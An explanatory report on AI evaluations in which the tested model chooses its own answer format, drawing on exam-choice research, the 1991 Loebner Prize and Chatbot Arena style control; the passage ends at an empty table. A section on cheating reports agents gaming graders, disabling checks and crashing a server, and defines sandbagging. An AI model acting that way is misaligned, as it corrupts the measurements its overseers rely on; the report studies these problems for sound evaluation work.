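# AI evaluations in which the tested system chooses the task format

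## What it means for a system to choose its own task format

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system a set of tasks and scores what it produces. Some evaluations leave the system almost no choice in how to respond, such as a multiple-choice exam in which it can only return a letter. Many others fix the task but let the system decide how to do it. For example, an instruction to explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old doesn't specify how long the explanation should be or which facts to include. The system decides both as it answers, and the answer may avoid whatever it would have got wrong. Its score may then overstate how well it would do for a teacher who wants exactly 200 words and the chemical equation.

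### Models and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, so when given a question, it produces an answer. The simplest evaluations of such a model consist of one prompt, one response and a rule for scoring the response. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. It acts, receives the result and acts again until it stops. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, includes free choice of method in its definition of an agent, a system that "determines independently how to accomplish tasks".

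The test setup is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and limits its actions. A score for an agent therefore measures the model and the test setup together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The article also distinguishes the transcript of a trial, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from its outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A tester who scores only the outcome lets the agent choose its route. Anthropic often prefers this because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

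### Three ways of scoring open-ended work

Testers can score a multiple-choice exam with only an answer key. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable responses, so testers usually score them by human votes, a second model acting as judge, or automatic checks.

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site converts these votes into ratings that account for the strength of each opponent. Unless the prompt mentions length or layout, each model chooses its own, so the two responses may differ in both.

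A model acting as judge grades each response against written guidance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for answers that typically ran from 100 to 400 words. Experts wrote the guidance on what made an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. For each new system under test, human experts typically also graded 50 answers so that the institute could check the automatic grades against theirs.

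Automatic checks suit work that a computer can verify. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, gives an agent a reported bug in open-source software and runs the software's own tests on the fix. Such checks are fast and repeatable, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another test of agents, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive test setup.

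### What the system may be free to choose

Task format means everything about the way of doing a task that the instruction could fix or leave open. It has at least six parts:

- Length: a chatbot can tell a cook whether boiled rice keeps overnight in one line or in six paragraphs.
- Style: a complaint to a landlord can be a stiff formal letter or a friendly note with bullet points.
- Content: a short life of a local composer can include her date of birth or pass over it.
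- Language: a message half in Spanish and half in English can get its reply in either, and a small program for renaming holiday photos can be in any of several programming languages.
- Tools: a system can add up a column of household expenses in its own text or run a calculator.
- Steps: a plan for a wedding can begin with the guest list or with the venue, and can come all at once or in twenty small pieces.

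In a free-format test the system chooses the format, and in an assigned-format test the tester sets it. A single test can mix the two, for example by fixing the language and leaving the length open. The right choice depends on the target use, meaning the real situation whose results the evaluation should predict, including who sets the format there. Someone who asks a chatbot for holiday ideas usually accepts the answer in any format, whereas a hospital that wants discharge letters will set their length, reading level and required contents.

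The construct is the ability that the tester wants to measure, such as summarising medical notes accurately. The International Network separates construct validity (whether the evaluation measures the concept it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones). Letting the model choose the format can damage both. Suppose that a model often gets drug doses wrong but, when it chooses the format, writes letters that seldom mention doses. A grader who looks for errors will find few. The score then misses part of the construct and misleads a hospital that requires doses in every letter. The network asks evaluators to score all models by the same rules, but its guidance leaves room for this problem because how far they standardise the conditions under which models respond depends on the evaluation's purpose.

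Leaving out the doses is avoidance, which means omitting or working around what a system does badly, whether or not it intends to. Not every free choice is avoidance, since choosing a good format is also a skill. The choice gap measures how many points a system gains from choosing its own format by comparing its free-format and assigned-format scores.

### Avoidance without intent

In this report, a system chooses a format when its instructions allow several and its output takes one of them. The system does not have to weigh the options. Training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earned good grades. If graders prefer a smooth answer that skips the hard part to an honest attempt that goes wrong, training will make skipping more common, even without any plan to conceal a weakness.

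The simplest way for a system to choose its own task format is to refuse to attempt some questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen attribute some refusals to trained behaviour, such as when a model responds to a question about emotions by saying that it is only a language model. They therefore find it useful to calculate the share of correct answers both over all questions and over those the model attempted. These scores can differ greatly. For example, a model that attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 54 right scores 54% over all questions and 90% over those it attempted.

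Pressure from a ranking can have a similar effect on what a system is good at. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which each model was a list of strengths in separate skills and each prompt was a mixture of those skills. At every step they added a new model that ranked first by Elo rating, the system used in chess. The models came to specialise in the skills most common among the prompts, at the expense of the rest, because improving those skills raised the average fastest. The simulation concerns the growth of skills and bears only indirectly on format, but it shows that a rating can produce lopsided systems without anyone intending it.

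Real models also have strong format habits. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all now old, to write the initial code for five projects poorly suited to Python, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. The prompts named no language, and each model answered each prompt 100 times. Python was still the most used language in 58% of cases, and Rust, which suits such work, never appeared. When the researchers asked the same models to rank languages for these projects, the rankings were a poor guide to what the models then used. Twist and colleagues think the likely causes are training data and later fine-tuning. They did not grade the programs, so the result is evidence of a default but does not show whether that default also protects the models from writing bad Rust.

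### Cheating, deliberate underperformance and selective reporting

Avoidance is easy to confuse with cheating on the scorer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it, and so undermines the measurement. They distinguish "solution contamination", such as finding a published walkthrough online, from "grader gaming", such as disabling the checks that a program has to pass. In one of the center's security tests, agents crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, and at least 4.8% of the logs showed an agent succeeding by cheating.

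Read broadly, that definition might include some choices of format too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating more narrowly, as an action that is out of scope for the task or against its explicit rules. Every model that AISI examined for cheating attempted it some of the time, and AISI uses the term without implying any intent to deceive. By this definition, a model that writes a short answer when the instructions leave the length open has not cheated. It has done real work within the rules, but it is uncertain how far the result applies to other formats. A tester can respond to cheating by closing the loophole, but can see the effect of a free choice of format only by comparing the results with those from an assigned format.

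*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations". Sandbagging makes a system look worse than it is, whereas avoidance tends to make it look better. Sandbagging can also leave evidence that avoidance does not. On a long test with two options per question, a system that knows nothing will get about half the answers right by guessing. One that gets only a fifth right must have known many of the answers to get so many wrong.

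A developer can also inflate a score by reporting only its best results. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let certain developers withhold weaker scores. In that case the developer selects among finished results after the votes are in, whereas a model that chooses its format does so within each response. Publishing every score would end the selective reporting but would not limit the models' choice of format.

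### The 1991 Loebner Prize

An early contest contains nearly all of these elements in a simple form. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge converse in writing with a person and a computer, on any subject, and try to tell them apart. On 8 November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston hosted what its organisers billed as the first real Turing test, with a prize endowed by Hugh Loebner. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who was a referee at the contest, gives a critical account of it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

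The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it added two rules. Each conversation had to stay on a single topic chosen by the entrant, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The six programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, dissatisfactions in relationships, second-grade school subjects and "whimsical conversation". Faults in rented computers reduced the human participants from four to two, who discussed Shakespeare and women's clothing, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Ten judges without expertise in computing, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, ranked the eight participants from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

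Both humans had a better average rank than every program. The highest-ranked program, which won the $1,500, was Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist III, whose topic was whimsical conversation. Five of the ten judges classed it as human. Its technique was crude. In the transcript that Shieber prints, a judge mentioned the dull weather, said he was ready for some fun and asked for a joke. The program replied with a stock remark about the weather, the judge's own sentence with the pronouns switched, and a long groan.

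Shieber argued that the trick lay in the choice of topic. Whimsical conversation is a style of talking rather than a subject, and this program's version of it was a string of non sequiturs. A program that had promised to discuss burgundy plainly failed if it started talking about the weather. Weintraub's program could change the subject, ignore a question or make grammatical mistakes and still be "operating as advertised", while any reply that happened to fit counted in its favour. The topic therefore ensured, before any conversation began, that bad replies would not count against the program. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, similarly told Discover (1992) that people accept nonsense from "wise men, poets, the mentally ill" and still take the speaker for human.

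Shieber named the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists had done no better than chance at telling its transcripts from those of real patients, which critics attributed to evasive and disconnected replies being typical of paranoia. The ban on trickery also protected Weintraub's program. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it, he gave two methods that were both against the rules: typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, and repeating a question several times.

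Weintraub's winning program, PC Therapist, received five "human" verdicts out of ten, while the other five programs together received three out of fifty. It is unclear how much of this wide difference was due to the topic, because the programs also differed in other ways and nobody tested PC Therapist on another topic, such as burgundy. The loss of two human participants may also have distorted the verdicts. The judges knew that at least two participants were people, so a judge who mistook one of the two remaining humans for a machine had to label a machine human instead. Epstein replied that this could have forced the error in only two cases, and that three of the five judges fooled by PC Therapist had ranked it above at least one human.

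Shieber argued that the committee had restricted the domain but left the task open. Withdrawing money from an account, for example, is a task within the domain of finance, and a tester can specify it and check whether it has happened. The organisers later dropped the topic rule, but entrants could still choose who their program pretended to be. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the internet to call for rescue.

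In these contests a programmer chose the format in advance, whereas a present-day model chooses it in each response. Anyone using the result faces the same problem in both cases. Five judges took PC Therapist for a person when it was free to be whimsical, but nobody could have inferred from this how it would do on a topic the judges chose. When does a free-format score predict performance in a format that someone else sets?

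## Why a score on self-chosen tasks can mislead

A free-format score predicts performance in assigned formats only if the choice gap is small. The gap depends on how often the system chooses each format and for which tasks. Exam researchers have long studied a similar problem in students who may choose which questions to answer, and linguists have found it in people writing in a foreign language.

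### The two parts of the choice gap

Suppose that a system can do every task in any of several formats, and let k stand for any one of them. Four numbers describe each format:

- mₖ is the average score when the tester assigns format k on every task.
- cₖ is the share of tasks on which the system chooses format k when it is free to.
- sₖ is the average score on the tasks for which the system chose format k.
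- wₖ is the share of format k in the target use.

The free-format score is the sum of cₖsₖ over all formats. The score that the tester wants to predict is the sum of wₖmₖ, provided that the tasks people bring in each format are alike on average. Subtracting this target score from the free-format score, and then adding and subtracting cₖmₖ, gives:

choice gap = Σ (cₖ − wₖ)mₖ + Σ cₖ(sₖ − mₖ)

The left sum, the selection part, is positive when the system chooses formats in which its average score is high more often than they occur in the target use. The right sum, the matching part, is positive when the system matches each task with a format in which it does that task well.

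Matching alone can produce a gap. Suppose a chatbot can answer questions with a paragraph or a table, and each format suits half of the questions. The chatbot scores 0.9 in the suitable format and 0.5 in the other, so it averages 0.7 if a tester assigns the same format to every question. If the chatbot always picks the suitable format, it scores 0.9. It still uses each format half the time, so if the target use does too, the selection part is zero and the entire gap of 0.2 comes from matching. If the chatbot always picked the unsuitable format, it would score 0.5, for a gap of −0.2.

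Whether the 0.9 is misleading depends on how the chatbot will be used. People who let the chatbot choose the format will get answers that score 0.9, so a test with assigned formats would underestimate the quality of the answers they get. But a company whose software accepts only tables will get answers that score 0.7.

### An example with three formats

The selection part can mislead even when the system has no skill at matching. An insurer might need a system to write short messages, full letters and completed claim forms in equal numbers. One candidate does well on messages and badly on forms, and in a free-format test it mostly writes messages. Its score in each format is the same whether it or the tester chose the format, so the matching part is zero.

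| | Message | Letter | Form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (mₖ) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Share when free (cₖ) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Share in target use (wₖ) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Contribution to free-format score | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.825 |
| Contribution to target score | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The candidate scores 0.825 in the free-format test and would score 0.60 at the insurer. A rival that scores 0.70 in every format has no choice gap, because the mix of formats doesn't affect its average. It scores 12.5 points lower than the candidate in the free-format test but would score 10 points higher at the insurer.

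Testing on more tasks does not help. With ten thousand tasks instead of two hundred, the tester would know the figure of 0.825 more precisely, but it would be just as far from 0.60. A record of which format the system used each time can help. Since the matching part is zero here, the tester can take the average within each format and reweight the three averages by the insurer's needs. But the candidate seldom writes forms, so two hundred tasks would yield only about ten of them. If each form either passes or fails, their average has a standard error of about 0.14.

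### Formats that the system never chooses

Now suppose that the candidate writes messages on 80% of tasks and letters on 20%, and never fills in a form. Its free-format score rises to 0.84, but its average on forms is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. Its target score could therefore be anywhere from (0.9 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.50 to (0.9 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.83. The rival's 0.70 lies within this range, so the tester cannot tell which system the insurer should buy. The candidate's free-format score is also slightly above the highest score it could get at the insurer, which would require flawless forms.

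The width of this range equals the share of the unseen format in the target use, here one third. If the tester cannot assume that the matching part is zero, the range is wider. A score of 0.9 for messages on the 80% of tasks where the candidate chose them means only that its average for messages over all tasks is between 0.72 and 0.92. By the same reasoning, its average for letters is between 0.12 and 0.92, and its target score is between 0.28 and 0.95. This last range is so wide because the tester has seen each task in only one of three formats, so two thirds of the relevant scores are missing.

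Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) applies the standard scheme, which goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 work, to exams. If the examiners lose a random bundle of scripts, the answers are "missing completely at random", and the remaining scripts are still a fair sample. If only students who passed part one go on to part two, the missing answers to part two are "missing at random", a confusing name that means the gaps depend only on results the examiners have. The examiners can then correct for the gaps. But if a student skips a question because she would have got it wrong, the gap depends on the missing answer itself. Such data are "not missing at random", and the examiners cannot tell from the recorded answers alone how misleading those answers are.

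Avoidance produces data that are not missing at random, because it removes the very scores that would have lowered the system's average.

### Exams with optional questions

Many written exams let students choose which questions to answer, such as three essay questions out of six. Choosing questions differs from choosing a format, but the arithmetic is the same. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991), in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*, explain the usual reason for offering a choice. An exam has time for only a few long questions, and an unlucky selection could hurt a student who knows the rest of the subject well. But when students choose, they take different tests. Choosing three questions out of six allows twenty combinations, some probably harder than others. Examiners normally equate different versions of a test by adjusting the scores for differences in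 difficulty. Wainer and colleagues point out that the traditional procedures do not strictly apply when students have put the versions together themselves.

To measure how choice affects scores, researchers need to know how students would have done on the questions they turned down. Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1995), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, obtained those answers with a design known as "choose one, answer all". Students marked which question they would rather answer in each pair of multiple-choice chemistry questions, and then had to answer both. Wang (1993), an earlier report of the experiment, gives the number of students as 213, all of whom had taken the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, a college-level test for American high school students. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee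 choice*, give the number as 225.

Some students chose especially badly between questions 11 and 12. Question 12 was much harder, yet about 20% preferred it. Those students did far better on question 11, so their choice would have lowered their marks in a real exam. The students who preferred question 11 did better on both questions than those who preferred question 12. Pena and colleagues take this, and similar results elsewhere, as a sign that stronger students are better at judging which question is harder.

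In an ordinary exam with a choice, examiners would have seen answers to question 12 only from the weaker group and answers to question 11 only from the stronger one. Question 12 would have looked even harder than it was, and question 11 easier. The experiment's designers concluded that fair tests with a choice are "only possible when it is unnecessary". Choice makes no difference to the score of a student who would do equally well on either question, but any other student's score depends partly on how well she chooses.

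Students seemed to choose better when the tasks were essays. In *Choice Among Essay Topics*, Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996) compared history students' scores on the topics they preferred and the topics they did not. Students scored on average about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic, in both United States and European history. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Still, 32% of students in US history and 29% in European history did better on the topic they had not preferred.

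If the examiners had given each student one of the two topics at random, the average would therefore have been about a sixth of a standard deviation lower than with free choice. This modest difference is the choice gap for this pair of essays, if the target use is an exam in which the examiner picks the topic. The share of wrong choices should be compared with the roughly one half expected if students had chosen by tossing a coin. Essay marks also contain enough luck that even a perfect judge of topics would sometimes score higher on the other one. These students knew something about their own strengths, but not enough for all of them to benefit.

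Bridgeman and colleagues also compared both essays with an external measure of students' knowledge of history. In US history, the preferred essay correlated 0.40 with that measure and the other essay 0.34. In European history, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.44. The chosen essay was therefore a somewhat better measure of historical knowledge, even though its score predicted the same student's performance on an assigned topic less accurately. A free-format score can have both properties. Someone who wants to rank students by their general grasp of history may prefer the chosen essay, while someone who needs an essay on a particular treaty has reason to be more careful with its score.

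In *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, Wainer and Thissen (1994) review the history and effects of letting examinees choose questions and largely oppose the practice. They argue that choice does not achieve its aim of drawing out each student's best performance, and that examiners cannot fairly allow it unless they can equate the questions. They call choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless whatever guides it is irrelevant to what the test measures. This exception would cover a choice between two colours of answer booklet, for example, but not between two branches of chemistry.

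They also judged that nobody can statistically equate portfolios, the collections of work that students assemble themselves, because each student may have a different version of the test. A free-format test of an AI system has much the same problem. If models decide the length, contents and layout of each answer, two models given the same hundred prompts may answer every one in a different format from each other.

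### Why equating needs assumptions that exam scores cannot test

Examiners often also have scores from a compulsory section. *The Optional Essay Problem and the Hypothesis of Equal Difficulty AP* (Allen, Holland and Thayer, 1993) studies this arrangement, in which each student takes a compulsory test and then writes on one topic from a list. The compulsory test shows whether students who chose one topic were stronger overall, but not how they would have done on the other topics.

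Suppose that half the students choose essay A and average 14 marks, while the other half choose essay B and average 11. Both groups have the same average on the compulsory section. It is tempting to conclude that B is the harder topic and to give everyone who wrote on it three extra marks. Suppose also that the students who chose A would have averaged 11 on B. Everything now turns on how the students who chose B would have done on A:

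- If they would have averaged 14, then topic A is worth three marks more to everybody, and the adjustment is fair.
- If they would have averaged only 8, because they had never studied topic A, then the average over all students is 11 on either topic. The topics are equally hard, and three extra marks would be a gift.

The recorded marks are identical in the two cases, so no analysis of them can tell the cases apart, and collecting more scripts of the same kind would not help. The examiners have to assume something about the unwritten essays.

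Item response theory, the usual statistical framework for exams, makes the assumptions explicit. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, assigns each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Given enough answers, a computer can estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty, so examiners can compare students who answered different questions.

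With optional questions, the estimates are reliable only under two further conditions, which Pena and colleagues take from earlier work by Bradlow and Thomas. First, the unanswered questions must be missing at random, so that students cannot tell which questions they would get right. Second, able and less able students must pick equally hard questions. Both conditions are hard to believe of real students, who choose questions because they hope to do better on them. In the chemistry experiment, the students' answers contradicted the first condition.

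Bradlow and Thomas simulated what happens when these conditions fail. Their 5,000 imaginary students answered 50 compulsory questions and chose one from each of 75 pairs. When the students could tell which questions they would answer correctly, the Rasch model underestimated the difficulty of all the questions, especially the optional ones, because the wrong answers that would have revealed their difficulty were missing. When ability influenced how hard a question students picked, the model made hard questions look harder than they were and easy ones look easier. The simulation shows the direction of these errors, but their size in practice is uncertain because very little is known about how strongly real students violate the two conditions.

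An AI developer can collect the missing scores instead of assuming them, which an examiner can seldom do. By running the same tasks both with a free choice of format and in assigned formats, the developer can estimate both parts of the gap. Wainer and Thissen asked exam boards to do something similar before offering a choice, by collecting answers from an unselected sample of fully motivated students. Students are hard to motivate for this, because they have little reason to try hard on a question they would have skipped.

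### What models of choice add

Some statisticians have tried to correct the scores by modelling the choice itself, treating a skipped question as data. *Evaluation of student proficiency through a multidimensional finite mixture IRT model* (2016) uses both a student's result on each exam and whether the student took the exam when it was due. The model then estimates both the student's ability and a second set of traits describing the student's preferences among exams. It was built for a case in which abler students were likely to attempt more exams in a given session, so missing an exam gave some information about ability.

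Pena and colleagues describe two other approaches and their limits. The first adds a personal choice effect, γ, to the Rasch model, so that the chance of a correct answer depends on θ + γ − b. This separates ability from the advantage a student gains by choosing. It worked better than the plain model in some simulations, but its developers acknowledge that it still fails if the choices violate either of the two conditions. The second, a model by Liu and Wang, estimates how likely a student is to pick each possible combination of questions, which is practical only for a short list. Choosing 20 questions out of 50 allows about 47 trillion combinations, and by the usual rule of ten students for every quantity to estimate, the examiners would need more than 900 trillion students.

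Pena and colleagues' own model uses less information about each choice. It counts how often students pick each pair of questions together and uses the counts to score how central each question is in the network of choices. If students choose according to difficulty, the score is a clue to a question's difficulty. In simulations with 1,000 students choosing 20 questions out of 50, the model estimated difficulty substantially better than the standard model did. The method still assumes that, after accounting for the pattern of choices, whether a student chose to answer a question doesn't depend on the answer she would have given. This assumption is weaker than the original one, but it also can't be checked from the exam alone.

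Choice can also make a test more informative. *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests* (Culpepper and Balamuta, 2017) models accuracy and choice together and derives conditions under which letting people choose makes their scores more precise. This result fits with the higher correlations that Bridgeman and colleagues found for preferred essays. But a precise score, which would vary little by chance, can still overstate how a system or a student would do on work that someone else selects.

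In *Spoilt for choice?*, a paper from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, Bramley and Crisp (2019) weigh the arguments for and against optional questions in British public exams. Students can show their best work and feel more in control, and they may be more motivated. But the board must write extra questions and train people to mark them, students must work out which combinations the rules permit, and those who choose a harder question lose marks unfairly unless someone adjusts the scores. Because these adjustments rest on the kind of assumptions described above, Bramley and Crisp advise against question choice unless there is a very good reason for it.

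When an exam lets students choose which questions to answer, much of the choosing takes place before the exam. Some students revise only the topics they expect to come up, and some teachers teach only the minimum number of topics the paper requires. A student in such a class may be offered six questions but be prepared to answer only three. AI training can have a similar effect if developers prepare a model mainly for the formats it will probably use in a test. The model's choice then reflects what it has practised, and the test gives little or no evidence about the formats it hasn't practised.

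### Language learners who avoided relative clauses

An examiner can see which exam questions a student skipped, but free writing has no list of questions, so nothing on the page shows what the writer left out. In "An Error in Error Analysis" (1974), the linguist Jacquelyn Schachter showed how easily this can mislead a researcher who counts errors. She criticized a method then popular with language teachers, who collected learners' mistakes to infer what the learners found difficult.

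Schachter collected 50 English compositions from each of four groups of learners, whose native languages were Persian, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. She looked at restrictive relative clauses, such as "who speaks English very well" in "I saw the woman who speaks English very well". Judging by the number of errors alone, the Chinese and Japanese writers seemed to have mastered the construction, while the Persian and Arabic writers seemed to struggle with it. She then counted the correct clauses as well and added figures for American writers for comparison.

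| Native language | Relative clauses written | Share wrong | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 174 | 25% | 43 | 131 |
| Arabic | 154 | 20% | 31 | 123 |
| Chinese | 76 | 12% | 9 | 67 |
| Japanese | 63 | 8% | 5 | 58 |
| American English | 173 | 0% | 0 | 173 |

The Chinese and Japanese writers used fewer than half as many relative clauses as the Persian writers. Persian and Arabic put the clause after the noun, as English does, whereas Chinese and Japanese put it before. Schachter argued that the construction was so foreign to the Chinese and Japanese learners that they mostly avoided it and used it only with care. Their low error rates reflected only the relative clauses they were willing to attempt.

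The bounds from the insurance example apply here too. The Japanese group wrote 63 relative clauses, with 5 errors, while the Persian group wrote 174. If a teacher had made the Japanese group write 111 more to match, its error rate would have been 3% if all the additional clauses were correct and 67% if all were wrong. The Persian group's 25% lies well inside that range, so the compositions do not establish which group was better at relative clauses, even though the Japanese group had the lower error rate.

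Ney (1982), in *Error Analysis and Transformational Linguistics*, used Schachter's finding to argue that a collection of errors is a poor basis for teaching. He quotes a later remark by Schachter and Marianne Celce-Murcia that knowing "what the learner won't do, and why" is as important for a teacher as knowing what the learner will do. The reason matters because a learner who rarely uses a construction may know it but find it risky, may not know it, or may have had no use for it in that composition.

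Kamimoto, Shimura and Kellerman (1992), in *A second language classic reconsidered*, concluded that Schachter's data neither prove nor disprove avoidance, and that her article omits details of method that a reader would need to decide. Kleinmann studied other English constructions, such as the passive, in 1977. He first checked that his Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers understood the constructions, and still found that the groups differed in which ones they used. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation, at least for his learners. Schachter's counts are still sound evidence for a narrower point, that an error rate is weak evidence about a construction that a writer seldom uses, whatever the reason.

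Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by requiring the construction and recording every failure to produce it. *Errors, avoidance, and L1 transfer in English relative clauses* (Bahar, Kunter and Kos, 2026) did this with 45 learners who spoke Sorani Kurdish. In one test the learners had to join two sentences with a relative clause, and in the other they had to translate sentences that contained one. Half the items required a subject relative ("the neighbour who called me") and half an object relative ("the neighbour who I called"). The researchers counted wrong answers and blanks separately and treated the blanks as avoidance.

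Object relatives were harder by both measures. Learners got 31% of them wrong and left 17% blank in the joining test, and got 30% wrong and left 23% blank in the translation test. For subject relatives, 14% were wrong in each test and 6% to 8% were blank. In the translation test, 39% of the object relatives that learners attempted were wrong, but counting blanks as failures raises the failure rate to 53%. Some blanks may have come from the 20-minute limit on each test rather than from avoidance, though learners left object relatives blank two to four times as often as subject relatives in the same tests. A separate group of 24 students wrote 48 essays, about 12,000 words in all, in which they could phrase things as they liked. The essays contained fairly few relative clauses, so Bahar and colleagues relied on the two tests for their main results.

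## Answer length and style

Length is the easiest part of a format to measure, because a computer can count it. Longer answers also tend to win comparisons. Scale AI, a data company, runs a chat ranking called Showdown, in which users compare two models' answers. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.) If models choose their own length, their ranking therefore reflects both the quality of their answers and the length. Several rankings now use statistics to try to separate the two, without telling models how much to write.

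### How votes become scores

Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings and then moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every model one number for its strength, β, and sets the chance that model A beats model B at

P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This model is the Rasch model used for exams, with an opponent in place of the question. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one.

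Only the differences between strengths matter, so the organisers can choose any starting point. Showdown sets the model Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000. By a convention from chess, a 400-point lead means the stronger model's odds of winning are ten to one, so one unit of β equals about 174 points. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes.

The formula also assumes that each model has the same strength for every voter. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 under Bradley-Terry and 0.43 under Elo. These users had asked 59 different questions on average, and some only 25, which is very little data for ranking up to 20 models. Much of the disagreement may therefore be noise, though the overall ranking still averages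 over people with different tastes.

### Style control

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added a correction for length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which it called style control:

1. For each answer, count the tokens, headers, list items and bold passages.
2. For each of these four features, subtract B's count from A's and divide by the sum of the two. Then rescale the results so that the features are comparable.
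3. Add the four results, z₁ to z₄, to the Bradley-Terry formula, each with its own coefficient γ:

P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

4. Estimate the strengths and the coefficients together from all the votes, and rank the models by strength.

Two answers of equal length and formatting have z = 0 on every feature, so the new strengths estimate how the models would compare in that case. The division in the second step makes the differences proportional, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

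Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists had absorbed part of the effect of length. Leaving any other feature out of the regression can distort the remaining coefficients in the same way.

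LMSYS adapted the idea from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues fitted the judge's choices with

P(model m beats baseline b) = σ(θ(m) − θ(b) + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b))·d)

Here θ is a model's general strength, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, d is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ reflects that models may respond differently to difficulty. The tanh function flattens out, so a length lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of three counts as 0.995. To get the length-controlled score, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the model's chance of winning. Other evaluations have since adopted the approach. Arena-Hard-v2, another test with a model judge, has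 a built-in length term, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used to check its results. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, also adjusts for whether an answer contains citations.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose voters compare models P and Q 1,000 times, and P's answers are often twice as long as Q's.

| Length of P's answer | Votes | P wins | P's share |
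|---|---|---|---|
| Twice Q's | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Same as Q's | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

Without style control, P leads Q by ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24, or 42 points. With a length term, z = 0 for answers of equal length, so the difference in strength is ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, and P trails Q by 70 points. Where P writes twice as much, z is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3 before any rescaling. P's share there is 60%, so −0.41 + γ/3 = 0.41 and γ is about 2.4.

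The reversal depends on the 200 votes between answers of equal length. If P had always written twice as much as Q, many combinations of P's strength and the effect of length would fit the votes equally well, so the two could not be separated. In a real ranking, votes on other models would supply the length coefficient, if length helps P as much as it helps them.

### Which models moved

These are some of the changes in rank that LMSYS reported when it controlled for all four features. Models could share a rank.

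| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
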